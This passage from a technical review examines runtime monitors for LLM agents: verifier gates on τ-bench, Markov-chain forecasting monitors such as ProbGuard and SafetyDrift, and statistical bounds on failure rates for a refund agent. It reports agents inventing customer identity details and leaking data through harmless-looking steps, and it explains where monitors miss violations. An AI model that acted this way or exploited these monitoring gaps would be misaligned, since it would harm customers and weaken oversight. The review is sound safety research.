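The highest safe success rate in any set-up was 5.3 per cent. Recovery, meaning that a task succeeded after at least one intervention, ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero for safety refusals in retail. The retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B rests on only three refusals. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain one. Some of the extra tokens went to planning and to judging harmless actions, so the increase overstates how many tokens blocking itself used.

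There is little sign that the verifier made the agents succeed less often, although the word "tax" implies that it did. Safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without a verifier, so it could hardly fall further. In the set-ups with a verifier, episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, not far below the 21.3 per cent for episodes with neither. Episodes with both succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time.

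The experiment also didn't test a strict gate. The verifier was the same language model that drove the agent, and if it rejected three proposals in a row, the software accepted the third anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures would have removed just one success, so most violations must have got through because the verifier approved them.

In the most common violation, agents invented identifying details instead of asking the customer for them, and the tool sometimes accepted these details. This accounted for over 93 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail. The verifier was instructed to approve identity look-ups, so it was unlikely to catch these violations.

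A strict gate for R1 would miss the same cases, because it relies on the tool's match. Sah and colleagues suggest also checking in ordinary code that every identifier in a call came from an earlier result. For the refund agent, the authentication details would have to come from the customer's own messages.

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier tax and rated the evidence for it "Very Low". They still treat it as a warning that blocking individual bad actions doesn't make whole tasks safe, and that reading is easier to defend.

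### Recovery with stronger models and better feedback

Sah and colleagues note that much larger models may recover differently, and later results suggest they do. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, put a gate written in ordinary code in front of agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the gate refuses an action, it returns an explanation of what was wrong and a suggested next step.

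The agents attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, four times with the gate and four times without it. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent in airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent in retail. The gate blocked something in 33 of the 150 airline combinations of model and task, and success on those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points. In retail, it blocked something in 72 combinations, and success on those rose by 8.3 points. The average cost of a run rose by less than 4 per cent.

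The benefit was uneven. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5 to 81.0 per cent.

Blocking can raise success because these benchmarks compare the final database with the correct one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can damage the database irreversibly, so refusing it keeps success possible. Cancelling the wrong booking is an example. Blocking helps less when the forbidden step does no lasting damage, as in Elkoussy and Perez's arithmetic tasks, where it made most models less accurate.

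Palumbo and colleagues didn't test the gate without its explanations, so their results can't separate the effect of feedback from that of stronger models. Sankar and colleagues did make that comparison, using five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters:

| Set-up | Task success | Refused actions later carried out properly |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72.7% | – |
| Refusal without explanation | 68.9% | 5.5% |
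| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 9.1% |

Feedback made recovery more common, but more than nine in ten refused actions still never went through. The difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. The largest model's success rate was lower with feedback (71.2 per cent compared with 75.9), although most of the tasks it lost involved no refusal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) also found that blocking alone can leave legitimate tasks unfinished and that the benefit of helping agents recover varies between models.

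The reply to *The Verifier Tax* is therefore convincing for strong models with a precise gate and useful error messages, but much weaker for small models. It also deals more with whether agents complete their tasks than with errors that the rules allow. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline test, 18.5 per cent of the gated runs still failed, although the gate blocked every action its rules forbade. Some were unfinished, and others may have reached the wrong result.

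Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge each run against the full written policy to find errors that their formal rules didn't cover. The model flagged 9.7 per cent of unmonitored runs and 6.5 per cent of runs with refusals and feedback. None of the flagged actions in the second group broke a formal rule. An audit found that some had been flagged by mistake, while others broke requirements that the formal rules left out.

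The shop still has to measure *q* for the refund agent. The monitor's log already shows which runs were blocked, so the shop can investigate a sample and count how many ended in a wrong refund.

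## Forecasting violations with a probability model of the agent

A forecasting monitor estimates the chance that the agent's run will reach an unwanted state, such as a broken rule, at some later step, and intervenes if that chance is too high. A monitor that blocks rule violations acts only when the agent's next action would break a rule, so it never acts on a wrong refund that the rules allow. A forecasting monitor can also forecast such errors if someone has found enough of them in past runs for it to learn from.

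### From recorded runs to a risk

The first step is to reduce each situation the agent is in to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the customer is authenticated" or "the claim is doubtful", because full descriptions, with every message and tool result so far, would almost never match between runs. Each combination of true and false values is a *state*. The next step is to count how often the recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. Dividing each count by the total number of moves out of the first state gives the probability of that move. The states and these probabilities form a Markov chain.

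Suppose the shop has 9,400 finished runs and has investigated every refund in them. It uses two states for a run in progress, "normal" and "doubtful claim", and two for a finished run, "resolved" and "wrong refund". Every run starts in "normal".

| From | To "normal" | To "doubtful claim" | To "resolved" | To "wrong refund" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (left 10,000 times) | – | 2,000 (0.2) | 8,000 (0.8) | – |
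| Doubtful claim (left 2,000 times) | 600 (0.3) | – | 1,200 (0.6) | 200 (0.1) |

Let *x* be the chance that a run now in "normal" eventually ends in a wrong refund, and *y* the same chance for a run now in "doubtful claim". A normal run can reach a wrong refund only by becoming doubtful first. A doubtful one can reach it directly or by way of "normal". So

$$x = 0.2\,y, \qquad y = 0.1 + 0.3\,x.$$

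Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = 0.1 + 0.06*y*, and therefore

$$y = \frac{0.1}{0.94} \approx 0.106, \qquad x \approx 0.021.$$

The risk from "doubtful claim" is slightly above 0.1 because a claim that returns to normal can become doubtful again.

Finally, the monitor compares the risk with a threshold. If the shop sets the threshold at 5 per cent, the monitor does nothing while a run is in "normal" and intervenes when the run enters "doubtful claim", for example by sending the case to a person for review.

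For larger chains, a *probabilistic model checker* does this calculation. Given a chain and a temporal-logic formula, it computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. It can also limit the calculation to a set number of steps. For example, the risk of a violation within two steps, starting from "normal", is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

A Markov chain does not record when something happened, so the checker handles deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. Suppose the agent must confirm each refund within ten steps. The countdown starts at ten when the refund goes out, falls by one at each step, and stops when the agent sends the confirmation. "Refund paid, three steps left" and "refund paid, eight steps left" are then separate states, and missing the deadline is another state a run can reach.

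### Warnings and false alarms

Even an accurate forecast produces many false alarms when the unwanted outcome is rare. According to the chain, 1,880 of the 9,400 runs reach "doubtful claim" at least once and would set off the alarm. Only 200 of them end in a wrong refund, so about nine in ten alarms would interrupt a run that would have ended without one. Raising the threshold above 10.6 per cent would remove every alarm, false or useful, because the chain has no riskier state for a run in progress.

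Judging a forecasting monitor therefore takes at least three numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of bad runs that set off the alarm, which is 100 per cent here. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good runs that also set it off, which is 1,680 of 9,200 here, or 18 per cent. The third is how long before the violation the alarm goes off.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests alarms for language models that get stuck repeating themselves and compares them with alarms that go off at random. Random alarms will sometimes precede a failure too, so a monitor should be judged only by how much better it does than they do.

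### ProbGuard in a simulated household

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a simulated household agent and a simulated self-driving car. A domain expert chooses the facts that define each state and rules out impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. For example, one rule forbids the household agent to stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The facts for this rule are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. In the recorded runs, the agent moved from the state "stove off, agent in kitchen" to a state with the stove on in 31 of 184 steps, or 16.85 per cent.

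A model checker called PRISM then computes the chance of staying safe from each state. When this chance falls below a set threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets it continue. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024 that is far behind current ones.

| What the monitor does | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
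|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the run below a 30% chance of staying safe | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the run below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the run below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the run below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard prevented most unsafe runs, leaving 2.6 per cent unsafe, but only 10.4 per cent of tasks were completed. At least 87 per cent of runs therefore ended neither unsafe nor complete. Stopping an agent early makes it safer even if the forecasts are worthless. If the monitor had stopped runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same 10.4 per cent, about 7.1 per cent of runs would still have been unsafe. ProbGuard's rate was clearly lower, so its forecasts did carry information.

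Warning the agent worked better than most of the stopping rules. For example, it led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 50 per cent. With warnings, the agent completed 47.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent at baseline, which Wang and colleagues describe as keeping 80.4 per cent of baseline completion.

### ProbGuard in a simulated car

The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so the driving results show how the method behaves but not how predictable language-model agents are. Wang and colleagues measured the average time between the first alarm and the violation in seven scenarios, such as running a red light or hitting another vehicle. They measured false alarms separately, on safe runs.

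| Alarm when the chance of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard warned before every violation at all three thresholds. However, the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the alarm also went off in every safe run. An alarm that always goes off will detect every violation with plenty of notice, but it doesn't help the driver distinguish unsafe trips from safe ones.

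ProbGuard's useful results came at the 30 per cent threshold. In four of the seven scenarios, it gave between 6 and 16 seconds of warning with no false alarms. In the other three it gave less than a second of warning, and in one of these the warning came a hundredth of a second ahead, which is less than the tenth of a second or so that the check itself takes.

### Thirty runs and a guarantee that needs more

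Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, fewer than their method's statistical guarantee requires. With enough runs, there is 95 per cent confidence that the chance of staying safe in the learned chain is within 10 percentage points of the true one. This requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving chains. For the household chains, they calculated a stronger guarantee that covers more kinds of property and requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They acknowledge the shortfall and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful with a realistic amount of data.

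The stronger version is not feasible for the car, which stays in the same state for more than 99.9 per cent of steps. Suppose that at each step the car has a 0.0001 probability of leaving its state for a crash and the same probability of leaving it for safety, so its long-run risk of crashing is one half. If the learned chain overestimates the crash probability by just 0.0001, the estimated long-run risk rises to two thirds. Learning a chain this sensitive accurately enough takes an enormous number of runs.

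Thirty runs may be enough for an agent that goes wrong 40 per cent of the time, since about 12 of them will contain a violation. They are far too few for the refund agent, because at a risk of 2.1 per cent, 30 runs have about an even chance of containing no wrong refund. Suppose the agent leaves the "doubtful claim" state six times in those runs, moving to "normal" twice and to "resolved" four times. Plain counting would then give an estimate of zero for the chance of a wrong refund.

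To avoid such zeros, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible move, a correction known as *Laplace smoothing*. The chance of moving from "doubtful claim" to a wrong refund becomes

$$\frac{0+1}{6+3} \approx 0.11.$$

The estimate is close to the true value of 0.1 only by luck, because an agent that never paid a wrong refund could produce the same six moves and would then get the same estimate.

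Even the full guarantee would be too loose for the shop. The rates of wrong refunds for agents A and B differ by 9.9 percentage points, and a margin of error of 10 points could hide that difference.

### SafetyDrift: separate chains for separate kinds of task

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) forecasts data leaks that result from a series of steps that each look harmless, such as reading customer records, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company. The model's state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The recorded levels of data sensitivity and tool power can never fall during a run, so the state keeps some of the run's history.

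They collected 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, covering 40 simulated tasks of four types, and fitted a separate chain for each type. The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within the next few steps is above a threshold. They tested it on 72 runs that they had kept out of the training data:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
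| Language model judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and each check took less than 0.01 milliseconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because they were prompted to judge whether the current action was a violation, not to predict whether one was coming.

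A much simpler monitor that looked only at the type of task would probably have done as well as SafetyDrift. Violations occurred in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs that involved system administration or debugging. Flagging every research, communication and data-handling run before the agent did anything would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent). These rates are nearly identical to SafetyDrift's. The chain may still help to decide when to intervene, but the detection results don't show that following the agent's state adds anything to knowing the type of task.

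The labels also inflate the violation rates. The labelling software records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't check what the email contains. An agent that removed the personal details would therefore count as having leaked them.

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This is because the only end state in their chain is "violated", with none for finishing the task. The refund chain would give the same result if the shop deleted "resolved" from it, since a run could then only move between the other states until it ended in a wrong refund. They note that real agents finish and stop, and they use the risk over the next few steps instead.

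### AgentGuard: separating choices from their results

Koohestani's AgentGuard uses a *Markov decision process*, which separates what the agent chooses from what happens next. For example, the refund agent might choose to look up an order, and the database might then return it or time out. Unlike ProbGuard, whose chain stays fixed once the agent is in use, AgentGuard updates its probabilities as the agent works and regularly passes the new model to the model checker Storm.

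Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent might search the code 75 per cent of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25 per cent. The checker can then compute the highest possible chance of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of remaining steps. If that number of steps becomes very large, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it before it wastes more money.

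The highest possible chance of success assumes that the agent makes the best available choice at every step, so it doesn't really forecast what the agent will do. To forecast that, the operator has to weight each choice by how often the agent makes it, which turns the model back into an ordinary Markov chain. Koohestani offers AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no detection or false-alarm rates. Developers also have to define AgentGuard's states by hand.

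### TRAC: sampling possible continuations

TRAC, a system by Alamdari and colleagues, forecasts violations by having the model continue the current run several times, three steps ahead. It labels the events in each continuation and checks them against the temporal-logic rules. The share of continuations that break a rule is the estimated risk. TRAC needs no recorded runs and doesn't build a chain. Its forecast depends on the whole history because the model takes all of it as input.

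When the risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC can respond in three ways. It can generate five candidate actions and take the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent in plain words what the rules still require, or take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested each response in 40 runs per environment, using the same three kinds of simulated environment as in their labelling tests. For every combination of model and environment, at least one response reduced violations, and the agents' task scores stayed about the same.

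They deliberately chose models that broke the rules fairly often, and sampling works much less well for rare violations. If the true risk is 2 per cent, ten sampled continuations will contain no violation about 82 per cent of the time. Sampling them would also take 30 model calls before each real step. A more important limitation for the refund agent is that TRAC leaves the inputs to later steps empty, so the continuations contain no replies from the customer. TRAC could therefore miss a wrong refund that the agent pays only after the customer's third request.

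TRAC uses a model to label events and logic to check their order, and this division of work beat language-model judges in the audits of finished logs. Even small models labelling events for TRAC did better than the largest models acting as judges. Alamdari and colleagues also gave some judges the correct labels for every step. This didn't reliably help, which suggests that the judges struggled mainly with the order of events, not with recognising them.

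This comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the reference answers came from the same logic applied to perfect labels, so only TRAC's labels could be wrong. A second experiment avoids this problem by using made-up event logs, in which the judges had to say whether one event was eventually followed by another. The smaller models began to make mistakes when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. The leading models handled this rule well, but their accuracy also declined with a more complicated one. Newer models may do better, but ordinary code can check the order of labelled events perfectly with very little computation.

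### When the present state leaves something out

A Markov chain forecast assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose the refund agent sometimes reads the refund policy early in the conversation and sometimes doesn't, and the shop's states don't record which. The 2,000 departures from "doubtful claim" might then divide like this:

| Earlier in the run, the agent had | Departures from "doubtful claim" | Straight to a wrong refund | Share |
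|---|---|---|---|
| read the policy | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% |
| not read the policy | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Both groups together | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

The chain uses 10 per cent for both groups, which is four times the actual risk for the first and a quarter of it for the second. If the shop intervenes only when the estimated risk is above 20 per cent, the monitor never triggers an intervention. If the chain also recorded whether the policy had been read, the same threshold would trigger an intervention on the 400 risky occasions, 160 of which lead directly to a wrong refund.

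*LatentRiskBench* (2026) contains test cases from online marketing in which the agent's last action looks harmless and is risky only because of what happened earlier. The cases were written to have this property, so they don't show how common it is.

A language model's predictions can also depend on history that is irrelevant to the task. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) trained a model on simulated events from an order book, the list of buy and sell offers at an exchange. The simulation generated each event from the current state of the book alone, so earlier events should not have affected the model's predictions. Yet the model gave the same buy order a probability of 0.278 after one history and 0.002 after another that led to the same state. An agent that reads its whole conversation before each step could vary its actions in the same way.

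Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption on their own data, and a statistical test rejected it. Their chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6 per cent when the previous level was also used, and to 83.6 per cent with a third level. They kept the simple chain because a monitor that used two levels detected the same share of violations with the same false-alarm rate. That was reasonable for their test set, but if the type of task accounts for most of the detections, more history could hardly have changed them.

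Their results also include a clear example of a model missing a relevant fact, the task type. In a single chain fitted to all the tasks, a run at the "mild" risk level had a 46.3 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5 per cent at the "critical" level. This was because runs at the mild level often came from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. In the separate chains, the chance of a violation rose with the risk level.

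### Choosing and testing the states

The choice of facts appears to account for much of ProbGuard's success. *Automata from Agent Traces* applied the same method to customer-service and programming agents, for which nobody had written suitable facts, and used the agent's latest activity as the state. The method had to tell failed runs from successful ones, and its score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. With the best of 20 settings picked for each dataset, the method scored between 0.525 and 0.723 across five datasets, including 0.566 on retail customer service, the domain closest to the refund agent's. The paper's own method, which adds more detailed measurements of what happens in each state, scored between 0.70 and 0.94.

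The same work found that 97 per cent of one programming agent's failures came suddenly, so a monitor that relies on detecting a gradual decline would miss most of them.

Adding facts helps only with enough data. Each new true-or-false fact can double the number of states, so ten facts allow up to 1,024, many of which will occur in few runs or none. *PrefixGuard* (2026) avoids choosing facts by hand by training a predictor on the whole run so far to estimate the chance of failure within a set number of steps. It also uses a small state machine to help people diagnose what went wrong. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a *hidden* Markov model for a series of tasks, inferring an unobserved state from the outcomes. This model still assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state.

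A shop can also test whether its recorded runs fit a chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes one test of whether the chain predicts how many steps successful runs take, and another of whether knowing the previous state as well as the present one improves the predictions. On 15 simulated sets of runs in which the previous state did matter, the first test never rejected the chain and the second rejected it every time. A chain can therefore predict the number of steps well enough to pass the first test and still be wrong about how the agent moves between states. The tests have so far been applied only to simulated runs, so the results don't establish whether real agents fit such a chain.

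The second test wouldn't catch the problem with the refund policy either. In the shop's chain, "doubtful claim" always comes directly after "normal", so knowing the previous state doesn't help predict what follows a doubtful claim. None of the states records whether the agent read the policy, so someone has to suspect that this matters and go back to the traces to check.

### Why more runs don't correct a bad choice of states

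If the shop collected 940,000 runs instead of 9,400, its estimate that 10 per cent of departures from "doubtful claim" lead straight to a wrong refund would be about ten times more precise. But the true figures would still be 2.5 per cent for one group and 40 per cent for the other. The statistical guarantee limits the difference between the learned chain and a true chain *with the same states*, so it applies only if such a chain exists. None exists here, because the next move also depends on a fact that the states leave out. Wang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate choice of states.

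The choice of intermediate states doesn't affect the chain's overall failure rate if the shop fits the chain to complete runs by plain counting, without smoothing. The risk at the start then always equals the share of recorded runs that ended in a wrong refund, because a complete run leaves each intermediate state exactly as often as it enters it. In the example, that share is 200 of 9,400 runs, or 2.1 per cent, the same as *x*.

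A shop that only wants to know whether it has agent A or agent B doesn't need a chain, because it can count the wrong refunds in a set of investigated runs. The chain is useful for telling risky runs from safe ones while they are still in progress, and a bad choice of states makes it worse at this.

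## Estimating a failure rate from repeated test runs

Suppose the shop runs the refund agent on 300 sample requests, investigates every refund and finds no wrong ones. The true rate of wrong refunds may still be above zero, and the shop needs to know how high it could be.

### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance that a run ends in a wrong refund. If *p* is the same for every run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a wrong refund is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs without a wrong refund is 4.9 per cent.

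The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that the test results leave plausible at a stated level of confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, a rate counts as plausible if it would produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time. The bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3, and statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

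| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong refunds in 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10 |

Thirty clean runs are enough to rule out agent B's rate of 1 in 10, but after 300 clean runs an agent could still make about 1,000 wrong refunds in 100,000 runs. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the shop would have to check about 30,000 runs and find no wrong refunds.

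The 95 per cent describes the method, which gives a bound below the agent's true failure rate in at most 5 per cent of such tests, whatever that rate is. The probability that this particular agent's rate is under 1 per cent also depends on what the shop knew about the agent beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

A good agent can also fail during testing. Agent A, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 95 per cent chance of paying at least one wrong refund in 3,000 runs. The shop can still calculate an upper bound by replacing the 3 in the formula with about 4.7 after one failure, or 6.3 after two. After one wrong refund in 3,000 runs, a rate as high as 0.16 per cent is therefore plausible.

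Tests of whether a model produces harmful text have the same limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful text once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 per cent chance of producing none on a 313-prompt test. The largest test it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a model that produces no harmful text on that test could still plausibly have a failure rate of 0.14 per cent.

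All these bounds assume that the shop recognises a wrong refund when it investigates one. If its investigators catch only 80 per cent of wrong refunds, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

Human approval can distort the count even more. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that gives an agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals in a row. Even a fair sample of ten clean runs would leave a failure rate of 25.9 per cent plausible. These runs aren't a fair sample, because a rejection resets the count to zero, so only runs that a person approved are counted. The record partly reflects how well the reviewer catches mistakes, but the operator needs to know how often the agent will make them without a reviewer.

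Testing alone becomes impractical for very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that establishing a rate of one in a billion requires roughly three billion clean runs. It proposes proving that most inputs can't cause a failure and sampling only the rest. The overall failure rate is then the share of runs the proof doesn't cover multiplied by the failure rate among those runs.

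The shop can use the same idea, since only a run with a refund can contain a wrong one. If one conversation in five leads to a refund, and 300 runs with refunds contain no wrong ones, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent among refund runs, or 0.2 per cent among all runs.

### Verdicts of "not enough evidence"

A test that can only return "pass" or "fail" will often return a verdict that the data don't support. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The tester sets a required success rate, runs the agent repeatedly, and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

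In Bhardwaj's example, the required rate is 0.85 and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90 per cent. The interval runs from about 0.789 to 0.958. Its lower end is below 0.85, so the agent hasn't passed, even though its observed rate is above the requirement. With 100 runs and the same observed rate, the lower end is 0.826 and the verdict is still "inconclusive". The agent passes only at 200 runs, when the lower end reaches 0.853.

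If the shop required 99.9 per cent of runs to be free of wrong refunds, 300 clean runs would also be inconclusive. Under Bhardwaj's method, the agent would need about 3,800 clean runs to pass. This is more than the 3,000 from the rule of three, partly because Bhardwaj's method uses a two-sided interval.

The shop should choose the requirement before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick one that the agent has already met. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the same advice.

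### Stopping a test early

A *sequential test* updates the evidence after every run and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. Suppose the shop does not know whether it has agent A or agent B. A clean run is 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 times as likely with A as with B, and a wrong refund is 100 times as likely with B as with A. The shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.11 after each clean run and divides it by 100 after each wrong refund. It decides on A if the score reaches 19 and on B if the score falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision to about 5 per cent whichever agent it has.

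The shop decides on A after 29 clean runs in a row, or on B if any of the first 16 runs produces a wrong refund. The test distinguishes only between these two rates. An agent that pays a wrong refund in 2 per cent of runs would complete 29 clean runs more than half the time, and the shop would then decide on A.

Bhardwaj uses a sequential test to check whether an agent still succeeds in 90 per cent of runs or has dropped to 80 per cent. Bhardwaj calculates that a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent hasn't got worse. If the agent has got worse, Bhardwaj gives an average of 34, but the paper's own formula yields about 54. The sequential test therefore needs roughly half as many runs in both cases.

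In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. Because every run passed, the evidence built up as fast as possible, and an agent that sometimes failed would have needed more runs. Even after 22 clean runs, a failure rate as high as 12.7 per cent remains plausible. That many runs may be enough to detect a drop in the pass rate to 80 per cent, but it is far too few for the shop.

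A sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance. The shop can't get the same reduction in runs by checking an ordinary confidence bound repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good. Suppose it tests an agent with a 1 per cent failure rate in batches of 300 runs and reports the first batch with no failures. Each batch has only a 4.9 per cent chance of being failure-free, but the chance of at least one such batch in 20 is 63 per cent.

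*AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that play games, deals with this by using a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, such bounds increase the number of runs needed by only a small factor.

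### How risk grows over many runs

Even when a single run rarely fails, at least one failure over a month of runs can be very likely. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 requests a month, the shop has a 63 per cent chance of paying at least one wrong refund each month. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of 1,000 unattended actions with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, where the average is five failures and the chance of at least one is 99.3 per cent.

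Which number matters more depends on how much damage one failure can do. The shop can plan around the expected number of wrong $60 refunds. If one failure could expose the whole customer database, the chance of at least one failure matters much more.

Benchmarks use two related measures for repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ, then *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do:

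$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \rho^k.$$

An agent with a 90 per cent success rate has a 99.999 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (pass@5) and a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). For writing code that someone will test, pass@5 may be the relevant figure, because one good attempt is enough. For issuing a shop's refunds, pass^5 is more relevant, because one correct refund doesn't reverse the wrong ones.

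*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that these measures have to be calculated for each task before averaging. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, and another succeeds always on half the tasks and 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Both average 90 per cent, but pass^10 is 35 per cent for the first and 55 per cent for the second.

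### When one hidden condition decides every run

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which they aren't. An agent makes two attempts, and a hidden condition decides both. If the condition holds, which has probability *r*, both attempts succeed, and otherwise both fail. Each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, but the chance that both succeed is also *r*, whereas for independent attempts it would be *r*². If *r* is 10 per cent, the chance that both succeed is 10 per cent, but assuming independence would give 1 per cent.

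A hidden condition can also make a clean record nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, an error in the refund agent's policy document makes every refund wrong. The long-run rate of wrong refunds is 1 per cent. If the shop does all 300 test runs on a single day, it has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 4.9 per cent if the runs were independent. The expected number of wrong refunds is the same in both cases, but here they are concentrated on the days when the document is faulty. Because all 300 runs use the same day's document, they amount to only one observation of whether it contains the error.

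Bhardwaj lists some ordinary ways test runs can lose their independence. A model provider may return a stored answer to a repeated request, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. The provider may also update the model during a test. Spreading the runs over different days, customers and system conditions helps, but it can't reveal a condition that never occurs during the test.

Repeating the same scenarios creates a similar problem. Milletarì and Kundu show this for an agent that attempts *M* tasks *N* times each. The variance of its average success rate, as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, is

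$$\frac{v}{M}+\frac{q}{NM},$$

where *v* measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks and *q* measures the average randomness between runs of one task. More repetitions shrink only the second term.

In a simulated example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, the average success rate was 48 per cent. Its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically is from the truth, was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the estimate look almost three times as precise as it was.

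The shop would make the same mistake if it wrote 15 refund scenarios, ran each one 20 times and reported 300 clean runs. In the extreme case where each scenario either always or never leads to a wrong refund, the repetitions add no information. The shop then has only 15 clean cases, and a failure rate of 18 per cent is still plausible.

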